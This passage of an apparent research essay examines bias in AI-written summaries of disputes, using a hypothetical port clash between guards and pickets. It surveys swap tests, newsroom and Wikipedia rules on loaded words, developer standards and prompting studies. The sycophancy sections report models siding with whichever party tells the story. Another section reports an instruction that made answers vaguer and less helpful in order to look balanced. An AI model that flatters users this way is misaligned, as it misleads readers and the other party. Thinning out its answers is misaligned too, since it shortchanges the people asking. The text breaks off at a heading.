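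As a baseline, Abboud and colleagues also kept the countries in place and changed only the opening line, to "Please consider the following scenario". On a sample of the conflict and tension scenarios, this produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 for swapping the countries in the same scenarios. So about two-thirds of the swap score was ordinary variation, and the swap added 1.24 points. On the control scenarios, it added 0.57. The difference was clearer for framing, which roughly doubled from 0.30 with the new opening line to 0.62 with the swap. A swap test on the port dispute would need a similar baseline, or researchers could easily mistake random changes of wording for bias.

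Another part of the score comes from models that engage with only one version. In a scenario where Yemen bombed Saudi Arabia, Qwen3.5-397B rejected the premise on the grounds that Yemeni forces have no means of dropping such a bomb, but it accepted the reverse scenario without comment. Leaving out all pairs with a rejected premise cuts Qwen3.5-122B's score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its 2.85 for the controls. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, refused about a fifth of the conflict and tension prompts but usually refused both versions, so even-handed refusals partly explain its low score.

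To check Claude's reliability as the judge, two master's students scored 50 pairs of responses without seeing its scores. They agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.75, but with Claude at only 0.50. Half of the sample, though, was made up of the pairs on which Claude and a second judge, GLM-4.7, had disagreed most. On the half chosen at random, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. GLM-4.7 gave higher scores than Claude but ranked the models almost identically. Hiding the countries' names from Claude lowered its scores for the conflict and tension pairs by only 0.25 points. These results make Claude's scores good enough for comparing models, but Claude and GLM-4.7 agreed least about severity, the dimension that matters most here.

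Among the pairs where one side came off better, the models favoured Israel over Iran in 171 of 193, Ukraine over Russia in 176 of 204, and the United States over China in 154 of 202. These figures are less certain than the overall scores. In a smaller sample, Iran's share rose from 13% to 36% when Claude, the judge, couldn't see the names, so some of the apparent bias may come from Claude's judgements. For Israel and Palestine, the direction reversed when Abboud and colleagues asked Claude the question differently.

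All of this concerns legal analysis of hypothetical events. The models had no article to condense and chose most of their own words, whereas a summariser can copy "attack" from the source. Summaries are therefore probably more even-handed than these responses, although no one has run the same test on summaries.

### Swaps in actual summaries

In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) took about 158,000 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 86,000 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each politician's name with the other's and ran the original and altered versions through four summarisers that predate today's chatbots.

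The three summarizers that wrote their own sentences, rather than extracting them from the article, named Trump less often than Biden in the same story. They also used the word "administration" less often in summaries about Trump, which made his actions look more like an individual's than a government's. The summaries differed most when the article was mainly about the politician. Zhou and Tan didn't measure severity, and they warn against reading the results as evidence of hostility to Trump, but the study shows that a name alone can change what a summary emphasises.

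The closest evidence on severity comes from social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used records that social workers in London had written about 617 older people. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a copy of each record with the person's gender changed, and excluded records that the change would make implausible, as well as pairs whose sentences didn't match in number and length. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

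Llama 3 (2024) showed no significant differences in the words it used for men and women. Google's Gemma (2024) described men's needs more bluntly than women's.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for men | Uses for women |
|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |

In one pair of summaries, a man was "unable" to meet his needs at home, while a woman with the same record "requires assistance with daily living activities". The word "despite" was more common in summaries about women because Gemma often wrote that they were managing despite their impairments. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to these as "health complications".

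The differences were real but spread thinly across many summaries. Gemma wrote about 3,700 summaries for each gender, so the gap for "unable" was about one extra use per 38 summaries of men. Gemma also used about 5% more words about physical health for men. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in its source, and found only 18 cases across all four models. The gap therefore came mainly from summaries that left out women's conditions or described them vaguely, which a check for invented facts would have missed.

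The study examined genuine summaries of genuine documents, so in that respect it is more relevant than Poli-Bias. But the documents were care records, which describe needs and involve no accusations. One pair of summaries by T5, a Google model from 2019, is closer to a dispute. In one, a man was "reluctant to accept" a cream for a rash. In the other, a woman with the same record "refuses care" and is "verbally and physically abusive". Russell could have used this example, though one pair can't show a pattern.

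*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), a more recent study of news, compares summaries with their sources instead of swapping names. In it, 13 models summarised coverage of 181 events, each reported by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. One of the study's five measures takes the two people, organisations or places that the articles and the summary mention most. A classifier labels the sentiment towards each as positive, neutral or negative, and the measure is the distance between the pattern of labels in the articles and that in the summary. Zero would mean the summary preserved the sentiment exactly. The models averaged between 0.28 and 0.34, and four prompts asking for fairer summaries barely changed this.

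The measure can't show whether the models favoured either party, because it records the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose 60% of the sentences about the company are negative in the articles and 30% are negative in the summary, with the rest neutral. Moving 30% of the sentences by one label gives a distance of 0.3. The average distance for the company and the union is then 0.3 whether the summary softens its treatment of the union by the same amount or makes the union sound worse by that amount. Researchers using this measure on disputes should report the change for each party separately, with its sign.

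A UCLA project could provide more direct evidence. It aims to measure how AI summaries of news about Israel and Palestine change the coverage's political lean, framing and facts, and to survey readers on how this affects their perceptions of antisemitism and Islamophobia. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public.

### When the user is one of the parties

The person asking for a summary often took part in the dispute. Models tend to agree too readily with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so a picketer and a guard who describe the same clash might each get an account that flatters them.

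Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested something similar with 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each conflict had two versions, one told by the person the forum had cleared and one by the person at fault. The models could only answer that the teller was or wasn't to blame. DeepSeek cleared both tellers in 43% of conflicts on its chat website and in 82.3% through its interface for software developers. Results from one way of accessing a model may therefore be a poor guide to another.

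A model may clear both people in a dispute without being inconsistent if each gives it a different account, since it may reasonably excuse someone whose version leaves out the worst of what they did. Christian and Mazor removed this difference by always giving the model both accounts of a dispute, such as one between roommates or colleagues, and changing only which party the user was. The two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and a small version of Qwen2.5, still largely leaned towards the user.

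*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models judged the same conduct differently when replying to the user than when evaluating it independently, and that their replies were more agreeable or more non-committal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person in a user's conflict less often than a non-sycophantic one did, and was much less likely to raise that person's point of view. A summary with these omissions would favour the user even if every severity word were fair.

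Christian and Mazor say sycophancy appears to result from training on users' preferences, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points to an earlier stage of training for at least one model. Before supervised fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 validated 4.7% of posters whom the Reddit forum had judged at fault. That rose to 62.0% after fine-tuning, then fell to 52.1% after preference training. If larger models follow the same pattern, the example responses developers choose for fine-tuning may matter more than the ratings they collect later.

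Sycophancy was weaker when users mentioned only their nationality. Abboud and colleagues added a line such as "I'm a law student from Russia" to some of their prompts, and compared responses to users from the attacking country and the country under attack. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of the response pairs shifted towards the user's country, and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. Only Qwen3.5-397B showed a reliable net shift, of 12 percentage points. Both Qwen models also treated the attacking country more favourably when the user came from there than when the user gave no nationality.

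A law student from a given country has less at stake than a guard who swung a baton, so this result probably understates the risk in personal disputes. The tests using Reddit conflicts involve personal stakes, but they measure verdicts about blame instead of wording. A better test would give a model the port article with "I'm one of the guards" or "I'm one of the pickets" above it, and compare how strongly each summary describes the same blow.

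### When identity is real information

The most serious objection to swap tests is that the right word can depend on who the parties are. If guards are allowed to use some force, "excessive force" makes sense for them, while "assault" would probably be the term in a similar finding against picketers. A model that changes the term after the swap is then summarizing the article correctly.

Background knowledge can also affect how likely an accusation is. Suppose unclear footage is three times as likely if the guards struck first as if the pickets did. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the guards started it at 75%. Someone who knew that these guards rarely start fights, and so began at 20%, should end at about 43%. The first person could fairly write "probably" and the second "may have".

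This argument is about certainty and gives much less support to changing severity. If the article establishes that a guard broke a picketer's wrist with a baton, the security firm's reputation doesn't change how severe the violence was. Past conduct might show that the blow was part of a pattern, which a summary can report as a separate fact.

Abboud and colleagues tested part of the objection by telling the models to assume the facts in each scenario were accurate. That lowered the scores of Qwen3.5-122B by 1.08 points, Qwen3.5-397B by 0.58 and MiniMax-M2.7 by 0.43. Part of these three models' uneven treatment therefore came from doubts about whether one version could happen. The instruction made no reliable difference to the other four models, which rarely rejected a premise for only one country, so such doubts don't explain their uneven wording.

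A model's background knowledge can be wrong or out of date. In Zhou and Tan's experiment, replacing Trump's name with Biden's made "Vice President" more common in the summaries, including those of articles from 2021, when Biden was president for nearly the whole year. A party's reputation can be unreliable in the same way, particularly if the model learned it from years of one-sided coverage.

The defence is weakest when the source already contains the relevant details. Men and women may differ on average in their care needs, but Rickman's records described what each person could and couldn't do, so the averages added nothing. The defence also fails for a summary of one document, such as the inspectorate's report, because softening the finding on the strength of the company's good reputation makes the summary less faithful.

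Zhou and Tan accept that treating politicians differently may be a sign of a nuanced model, but say this doesn't justify every difference. One test is what fact would justify the stronger word, and whether the summary could state it. "The same firm paid compensation for two earlier beatings" would be relevant to an account of the port dispute, provided it was true and the summary named the source. Readers could then check the claim and the company could answer it, which they can't do if the summary only changes "hit" to "savagely beat".

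## Written rules for severity language

Newsrooms and encyclopedias had to decide how to use words like "massacre" long before language models wrote summaries, and many wrote down their rules. These mostly cover a few words that draw complaints, such as "terrorist" and "genocide". Editors wrote them for people covering an event from several sources, so the rules suit a summary of the whole port dispute better than a summary of the union's leaflet, where fidelity to the leaflet matters most.

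### "Terrorist", "massacre" and "officer-involved"

BBC journalists may report that somebody else calls a group terrorist, but may not call it that themselves. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *BBC Rebukes Presenter for Calling Hamas a Terror Group* quotes the guideline that the term "should only be used with attribution" and reports that the BBC's complaints unit ruled against a presenter who broke it. According to Press Gazette's *BBC defends decision not to use word terrorist in Hamas reporting*, the BBC has this rule because the word can be a barrier to understanding and terrorism is an emotive subject with political overtones. The British government bans Hamas as a terrorist group and says it commits terrorism, but BBC journalists still have to attribute the word. BBC's *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* lists the language around "terrorist" as one of the two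 biggest issues that arose in the consultation.

Under a similar rule in the Reuters handbook, journalists can write about terrorism in general but need attribution to apply the word to a particular person, group or event. The Associated Press (AP) keeps the word out of its own accounts of specific acts and asks writers to describe the particular atrocities, massacres or bombings instead. The replacement can therefore be a word as severe as "massacre". That makes some sense, because "massacre" mainly reports that somebody killed many people, which a journalist can check, while "terrorist" also depends on the attackers' aims and on whose violence counts as legitimate. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because "massacre" also implies that the victims could hardly defend themselves, and the parties often disagree about that.

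Global Voices' *How do you feel about the terms terrorist, terrorism and terror?* describes a stricter policy. Editors at this international network of writers agreed to avoid all three words, partly because the words have no universal definition and partly because governments use them to criminalise dissent. Writers who followed the policy literally would have trouble reporting that a prosecutor had charged someone with terrorism.

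Fewer rules deal with words that are too mild. The BBC's *War, Terror and Extreme Violence, Disaster and Disorder* warns against "unduly sanitised" reporting as well as unnecessary offence. AP's stylebook is more specific, advising against "officer-involved shooting" because the phrase is vague jargon and readers need to know who shot whom. "Guard-involved incident" would have the same fault in the port dispute.

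A rule that covers only listed words can favour one side even when everybody follows it. Governments tend to accuse armed groups of terrorism, while armed groups and their supporters tend to accuse governments of massacres or war crimes. If the rule requires attribution for "terrorist" but not for "massacre", it softens only the governments' accusations. At the port, a ban on "brutal" but not on "thuggish" would create a party gap if the union preferred "brutal" and the company preferred "thuggish".

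### How Wikipedia handles contested words

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have the most detailed public rules. The Signpost, a newspaper written by the editors, quotes their neutral point of view policy in a draft article. The policy begins from the idea that "Wikipedia aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them". Articles should include all the significant views in reliable sources and give each "due weight", roughly in proportion to its standing in those sources. The policy also warns editors not to state seriously contested claims as facts or present uncontested facts as opinions.

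The style manual has separate guidance that editors should avoid contentious labels such as "terrorist", "freedom fighter" and "extremist" unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject. Even then, editors should attribute the label in the text. The BBC's rule doesn't require wide use, but under the style manual, a single politician calling a group terrorist isn't enough. Editors can use an established name such as "Boston Massacre" without attribution, even though it implies a judgement, because most sources call the event that.

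If each organisation treated "brutal attack" as it treats its own contentious labels, the results might look like this:

| Rule | What the writer does | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, Reuters | Attributes the word | "what the union called a brutal attack" |
| AP | Replaces it with particulars | "a clash that left 14 people with injuries, two of them fractures" |
| Global Voices | Avoids it | "violence at the port gate" |
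| Wikipedia | Checks that reliable sources widely use it, then attributes it | "what the union and several newspapers called a brutal attack" |

Sometimes editors compromise by keeping both sides' words. In June 2024, two Wikipedia articles covered the same Israeli raid. "2024 Nuseirat rescue operation" followed the official Israeli account, and "Nuseirat refugee camp massacre" relied on figures from Gaza's health ministry. Editors merged them in January 2025 as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". The title works because "rescue" refers to the hostages and "massacre" to the people killed. "Scuffle and brutal attack" wouldn't work for the port, because the two terms are rival descriptions of the same blows.

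### The opening of "Gaza genocide"

Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza began in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In mid-2024, after a long debate, editors shortened the title to "Gaza genocide". Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* shows that by November 2025 the article's first sentence defined the genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. The same paragraph ended by naming bodies that had recognised the genocide, including a United Nations commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars.

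Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, objected on the article's discussion page on 2 November. An editor had already locked the article after earlier disputes. Wales could not impose a change because he has no special editorial privileges, as Wilmot (2026) explains in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*

Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) reports that Wales objected that the page stated a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's own voice. He wanted it to begin by saying that multiple governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide, and to separate facts about conduct and casualties from their legal description. Israel denies the charge, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

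Other critics objected that Wikipedia was inconsistent. JNS's *In new change, main Wikipedia Israel entry says Jewish state committing genocide* pointed out that Wikipedia's main article on Israel stated genocide as fact, while its main article on China reported that "some" had described the treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide or crimes against humanity. This comparison shows that the two articles used different wording, but whether they should have depends on how strongly reliable sources support each charge. An editor could also remove the inconsistency by strengthening the wording of the China article.

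Editors who defended the sentence replied that Wikipedia has never given all views equal weight. One asked why the opinions of largely impartial UN bodies and human rights scholars should count the same as those of partisan governments. Another compared Wales's proposal to presenting the shape of the Earth as debatable. Editors had also spent dozens of hours on the existing text. The next month CAIR, an American Muslim advocacy group, published *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), which urged Wikipedia's trustees and editors to block the interventions by its co-founders Wales and Larry Sanger.

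Both camps accepted the rule against stating seriously contested claims as facts, but they disagreed about whose dissent makes a claim seriously contested. The charge of genocide plainly qualifies if governments count. If only independent experts count, the answer depends on how many dissent and how good their reasons are. The comparison with the Earth's shape is weak, because genocide has a legal definition that turns on intent, and a court is still considering whether Israel's conduct meets it. But Wales's sentence is also seriously flawed, because "described or rejected" leaves out who did which. Readers can't tell that a UN commission made the finding and that the accused government is among those rejecting it.

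A sentence could avoid both problems by saying who made the finding and where the legal process stands: "A UN commission of inquiry found in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza; Israel denies this, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled." Supporters of the existing text could object that citing one commission understates how widely experts agree, and Wales's supporters could object that the sentence leads with the accusation. Both objections concern which findings to list, so either would be easier to settle than the original dispute.

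The stage a legal case has reached is easy to misreport. Al Jazeera describes the International Court of Justice's first ruling, in January 2024, as finding enough evidence to show a likelihood of genocide. The court actually found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible, including the right to protection from genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later said that it had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible. A model could therefore summarise the news report accurately and still misstate the ruling.

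In November 2026 the article still opened with the disputed sentence. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) notes that AI chatbots get much of their information from Wikipedia, so the wording also matters to people who never visit the site. If a chatbot repeated the first sentence without the list of bodies at the end of the paragraph, its users would not see the grounds for the judgement.

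### What AI developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published standards for how their models should handle political questions. These standards are mostly about giving each side a fair hearing and only partly about word choice.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, set an objective point of view as the default. Models should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and attribute them where feasible. This resembles Wikipedia's policy. A less prominent rule may matter more for summaries. When users ask a model to transform a text, for example by translating it, the model should change only what they asked it to change. If that rule extends to shortening a text, a model asked to condense the union's leaflet should keep the accusation as strong as it is in the original.

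In October 2025 OpenAI also published a definition of political bias with five axes:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** echoing and amplifying the slant of the user's question.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one perspective where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side.
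- **Political refusals:** declining to engage with a political question without a good reason.

The first three are at least partly about wording, and a model that adopted "brutal attack" as its own description could fail on personal expression. The example of scare quotes creates a difficulty because a summariser may put "brutal attack" in quotation marks only to show that the phrase is the union's, but a union member who asked the question could take the marks as mockery. Writing that the union called it a brutal attack, without quotation marks, gives the same attribution with less risk of offence.

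Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and to give balanced information on contested questions. It also says that this does not justify false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. These instructions conflict when a word is both loaded and accurate, as "massacre" can be. The constitution gives no test for when a severe word is loaded, and a model that treated every severe word as loaded would always choose a milder one, such as "incident".

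Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help with opposing political positions. A grading model compares the two answers for depth and quality, and checks for acknowledgment of opposing views and for refusals. The evaluation resembles a swap test, but it swaps the position the user wants help with and doesn't check whether the model uses the same word for the same act.

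| Standard | Parts about wording | Parts about balance of content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Attribute views; leave alone what the user didn't ask to change | Describe significant views fairly |
| OpenAI's definition of bias | Invalidation, escalation, personal expression | Asymmetric coverage, refusals |
| Anthropic's constitution | Neutral over loaded terms | Balanced information without false balance |
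| Anthropic's evaluation | Tone, at most as part of the comparison | Equal help, opposing views, refusals |

None of these standards gives a rule for choosing between "rough", "violent" and "brutal", and models may not follow the rules that do exist.

### A flowchart with a standard for each kind of request

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) judge neutrality by looking at the request and the answer together, because someone who asks for the union's press release wants different language from someone who asks what happened at the port. They interviewed senior people from fields such as journalism, intelligence and law about how they judge AI answers on political news, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart. An evaluator first decides what kind of prompt the user wrote, then applies the rules for that kind to decide whether the answer is neutral.

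| Kind of prompt | What the answer should do | Example from the port |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Argue the requested position; refusing is a failure of neutrality | "Write the union's case against the guards" |
| Loaded | Correct the premise without overcorrecting | "Why did the guards try to kill the pickets?" |
| Normative | Present the positions evenly without steering | "Should ports hire private guards?" |
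| Open-ended | Claim nuance only where the matter really is complex | "Was the inspectorate's report fair?" |

Two of the faults the flowchart covers apply directly to disputes. They are false balance and attributing the two sides' claims unequally, as in "the company explained" but "the union alleged". Evaluators get pass and fail examples, and tests in which they substitute or remove something. For the port dispute, they could replace "alleged" with "explained" and check whether the sentence now favours the union.

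Two experts applied the rules to about 160 answers and agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. This was much better than the model judges tested by Vlahos and colleagues, though the tasks differed. An automated judge built to follow the experts scored 0.86 on F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The experts agreed somewhat less (0.65) on whether a slanted answer leaned left or right.

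Agreement of this kind doesn't show that the rules are right, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set different ones. They also found that judges built with expert guidance did much better than those built without it, but they tested this only for the quality of an answer's sources, not for neutrality.

The main gap here is that none of the categories they name covers requests to summarise a document. Under the rule for directed prompts, a model given the union's leaflet should just carry out the request, but under the rule for loaded prompts it should correct the leaflet's false premises. A flowchart would need a separate branch for summaries, which should be judged by how faithfully they represent the leaflet.

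### Words with numbers attached

Some institutions fix what a word means. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) gives American intelligence analysts seven levels of likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar list for its authors.

| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
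| almost no chance | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
| almost certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" for an intelligence analyst but not for a climate scientist, so readers need to know which list the writer used to know what the word means. ICD 203 also forbids analysts to combine a level of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can lead readers to confuse the strength of the evidence with the chance of an attack, much as "possibly brutal" mixes certainty with severity.

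Readers often don't interpret terms as the lists define them. In a 24-country study that Budescu and colleagues published in 2014, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in 2019. Without guidance, 32% of interpretations matched the official ranges. Letting people open the table in a new window, or see the range by hovering over the word, helped little. Putting the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the figure to 66%.

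Models have begun to use these lists too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on simulated sets of 100 probability estimates, for example of a flood or of a patient having cancer. The models had to choose one of the seven IPCC terms in the table. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, almost always chose stronger terms for higher probabilities, scoring 0.96 out of 1. On average, its choices were within about 8 percentage points of the midpoints that experts give these terms. Seven of the other models, most of them small, had average errors of 24 to 41 points.

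The models also had to describe how uncertain the estimates were, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". None scored above 0.40 on the main measure, and all kept to moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", similar to how Claude Haiku 4.5 merged degree modifiers in Tabach's experiment. The low scores are partly due to the task. The measure penalised models for leaving terms unused, but even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it isn't clear that any set deserved "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

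GPT-5.4 did far better with likelihood terms, which have published ranges, than with uncertainty terms, which have none that writers widely share. Severity words also lack widely shared ranges.

### Whether severity could have a scale

Probability can be expressed as a number, so words for it can be checked against outcomes. If an analyst calls 100 events "likely" and only 30 happen, the analyst has misused the word by the standards of ICD 203. Counting outcomes can't show whether a severity word such as "brutal" was accurate.

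Medicine comes closest to an exception. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades each injury from 1 to 6: minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and maximal. A simple broken wrist is usually a 2. To describe a patient with several injuries, doctors take the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured parts of the body and add the squares:

Injury Severity Score = *a*² + *b*² + *c*²

A picketer with a broken wrist (rated 2) and a bruised cheek (rated 1) scores 4 + 1 = 5, while a guard with one critical head injury (rated 5) scores 25. The scale works because it is meant to predict a specific outcome. Researchers in the 1970s chose to square the ratings because the result tracked death rates better than a plain sum did.

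However, it measures harm to bodies, not conduct. A wrist broken by a baton gets the same grade as one broken in a fall, and a shot that misses gets none. A model writing a summary could use the grades to describe injuries, writing "moderate injuries" only where a doctor would, but they wouldn't help it choose between "scuffle" and "attack".

Legal categories can grade conduct by both injury and intention. In England and Wales, causing grievous bodily harm with intent carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, while inflicting the same harm without that intent carries a maximum of five years. But legal bodies can grade the same acts differently. In 1976 the European Commission of Human Rights decided that five interrogation techniques that British forces had used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, amounted to torture. Two years later the European Court of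 Human Rights decided that they were inhuman and degrading treatment but not severe enough to be torture. In 1999, in a case against France, the court said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future. A summary that uses a legal term therefore needs to name the body that applied it, and preferably give the date.

A publisher could still build its own scale by having a mixed panel rate the severity of a few dozen reference acts, from a shove to a fatal beating, and allowing "brutal" only for conduct at least as bad as a chosen act. The cut-off would be arbitrary, but so is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely". The harder problem is that conduct varies in several ways at once. People may agree that one blow did more damage than another, but disagree about which was worse if the weaker blow hit somebody on the ground.

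Such a scale would probably help writers more than readers. It could stop a model from calling one beating "rough" and an identical one "brutal". But the experiment by Wintle and colleagues suggests that readers would ignore a glossary and need the explanation beside the word. In a phrase like "brutal (repeated baton blows to people on the ground)", though, the word adds little to the details.

### A draft specification for the port dispute

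The author wrote the five rules below by combining ideas from the standards above. No newsroom or developer has adopted or tested them. They are for summaries that draw on several sources to describe an event.

1. **Particulars first.** Begin with who did what and with the deaths, injuries and numbers that the record supports.
2. **Attribute contested words.** If a party disputes a severity word, use it only with the name of whoever chose it, and introduce both sides' words with the same verb.
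3. **Use a finding's own term.** Name the body that made the finding and the stage it has reached, such as a charge, a verdict or an appeal.
4. **Keep hedges.** If the source has "may have", so should the summary. Add no new doubt.
5. **Apply one threshold.** Use a severity word for one side's act only if the same act by the other side would get it too.

Applied to the article about the port, they might produce this:

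"Fourteen people were injured, two with fractures, in a clash between guards and pickets at the port gate. An inspectorate found that three guards used excessive force. The union called the clash a brutal attack and the company called it a regrettable scuffle."

That is 44 words. If there is room for only 28, the last sentence can be cut, because removing both parties' descriptions together favours neither. "Clash" is the summariser's own word, so it has to meet the first rule like any other detail. It is accurate if both sides used force. It would be false, even though it sounds neutral, if the footage showed guards hitting pickets who never hit back.

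The rules do much worse with harm that builds up. Suppose that in the six weeks before the clash, company staff parked outside a union organiser's house on 40 nights, made about 300 silent phone calls to it and photographed the organiser's children at school. One night a picketer threw a brick through a manager's window. Nobody was hurt and no official body investigated. The union calls the company's conduct a "campaign of terror", and the company calls it "routine security monitoring". A summary could follow every rule and read:

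"A picketer threw a brick through a manager's window, and company staff parked outside a union organiser's house. The union called the company's conduct a campaign of terror, and the company called it routine security monitoring."

Most readers would conclude that the picketer did the worst thing and that the union was exaggerating. The first rule gives more weight to acts that leave visible damage. The fifth compares one act with another, and parking a car is milder than throwing a brick. The third doesn't apply because there is no finding. The second stops the summariser from writing "intimidation" because the company disputes it, so any party can keep a plain word out of the summary by disputing it.

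Counting repetition as a particular fixes some of this. The summary could then read: "Company staff parked outside a union organiser's house on 40 nights, made about 300 silent calls and photographed the organiser's children; a picketer threw a brick through a manager's window." But somebody has to decide which acts belong to the pattern, and the union could add every company car that passed the house. Under the second rule, the summariser could also disregard a denial made without evidence, but would then have to judge whose denial makes a word contested, which is the question that divided Wales and the other Wikipedia editors.

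## Getting a model to follow the rules

Developers can put a rule about severity words in a model's prompt or train the model to follow it. Prompting takes fewer resources, but it often works only partly. For example, models told to keep doctors' expressions of uncertainty still left out many of them. Training can change a model's behavior more deeply, but developers first have to turn the rule into a score a computer can calculate, and most of the scores researchers have chosen don't measure severity.

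### Prompts that keep a disagreement

Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, tested four prompts on conflicting accounts of the Night Attack at Târgoviște, a battle in 1462 between Vlad the Impaler and the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. Their system extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles and used a language model to pair conflicting claims, such as those about whether the attack succeeded. A model then summarised the claims, and an LLM judge scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

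| Prompt | Instruction, in brief | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | Write a diplomatic report that both sides would accept | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Academic | Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | Keep the conflict, attribute each claim and don't resolve the dispute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard prompt did badly because the model tried to settle the conflict, often by adopting one side's version. The adversarial prompt's perfect scores are much less informative than they look, because they cover a single battle and Creanga and colleagues don't report how many summaries they scored or which model wrote them. Human annotators checked the part of the study on citations, but not the summaries.

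The scoring was also close to circular. The study defines a neutral summary as one that presents the conflict and attributes each claim without endorsing either side, which is almost exactly the instruction in the adversarial prompt. A score of 1.00 therefore means that another model judged the summary to have followed the instruction. Readers in Romania and Turkey might still find the summary unfair.

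The academic prompt didn't mention the conflict, but it raised neutrality from 0.47 to 0.97. That left very little room for the explicit instruction to improve the score, at least on this judge's scale. A harder set of disputes might show a difference between the two prompts.

A summary of the port dispute could satisfy the adversarial prompt by saying that the union reports a brutal attack and the company reports a regrettable scuffle. It would keep the conflict and attribute both claims, but omit the inspectorate's finding that three guards used excessive force. Creanga and colleagues recognise this danger and say that future systems will need rigorous fact-checking to avoid false balance. A prompt for disputes should at least include something like the draft specification's rule about findings.

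A larger test of prompting found a trade-off. Anthropic adds instructions about even-handedness to conversations on Claude's website, but not to requests that developers send directly to the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without these instructions on 1,000 pairs of requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. The instructions raised the model's score for treating the two sides alike from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered its score for helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from fully to partly helpful; a model can make two answers more alike by making both vaguer.

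### Learning from experts' summaries

Researchers were training models to write neutral summaries before ChatGPT appeared. For *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American coverage of the same event alongside an expert's neutral summary. They trained BART-large, a model with 406 million parameters, to produce the expert's summary from the three articles. Their best version wrote a neutral headline before the summary.

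To measure bias, they used a word list with scores from 0 to 1 for valence (pleasantness) and arousal (emotional intensity):

bias score = sum of the arousal of every word in the summary that is absent from the expert's summary and has a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35

Lower scores are better. The average was 3.32 for a version of BART trained on ordinary news summaries, 2.85 for one trained on the experts' summaries and 2.53 for the version that wrote a headline first. However, the headline version did worse on an automatic check for invented content, with a score of 46%, compared with 58.5% for the version without headlines.

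### Why an arousal score favours deletion

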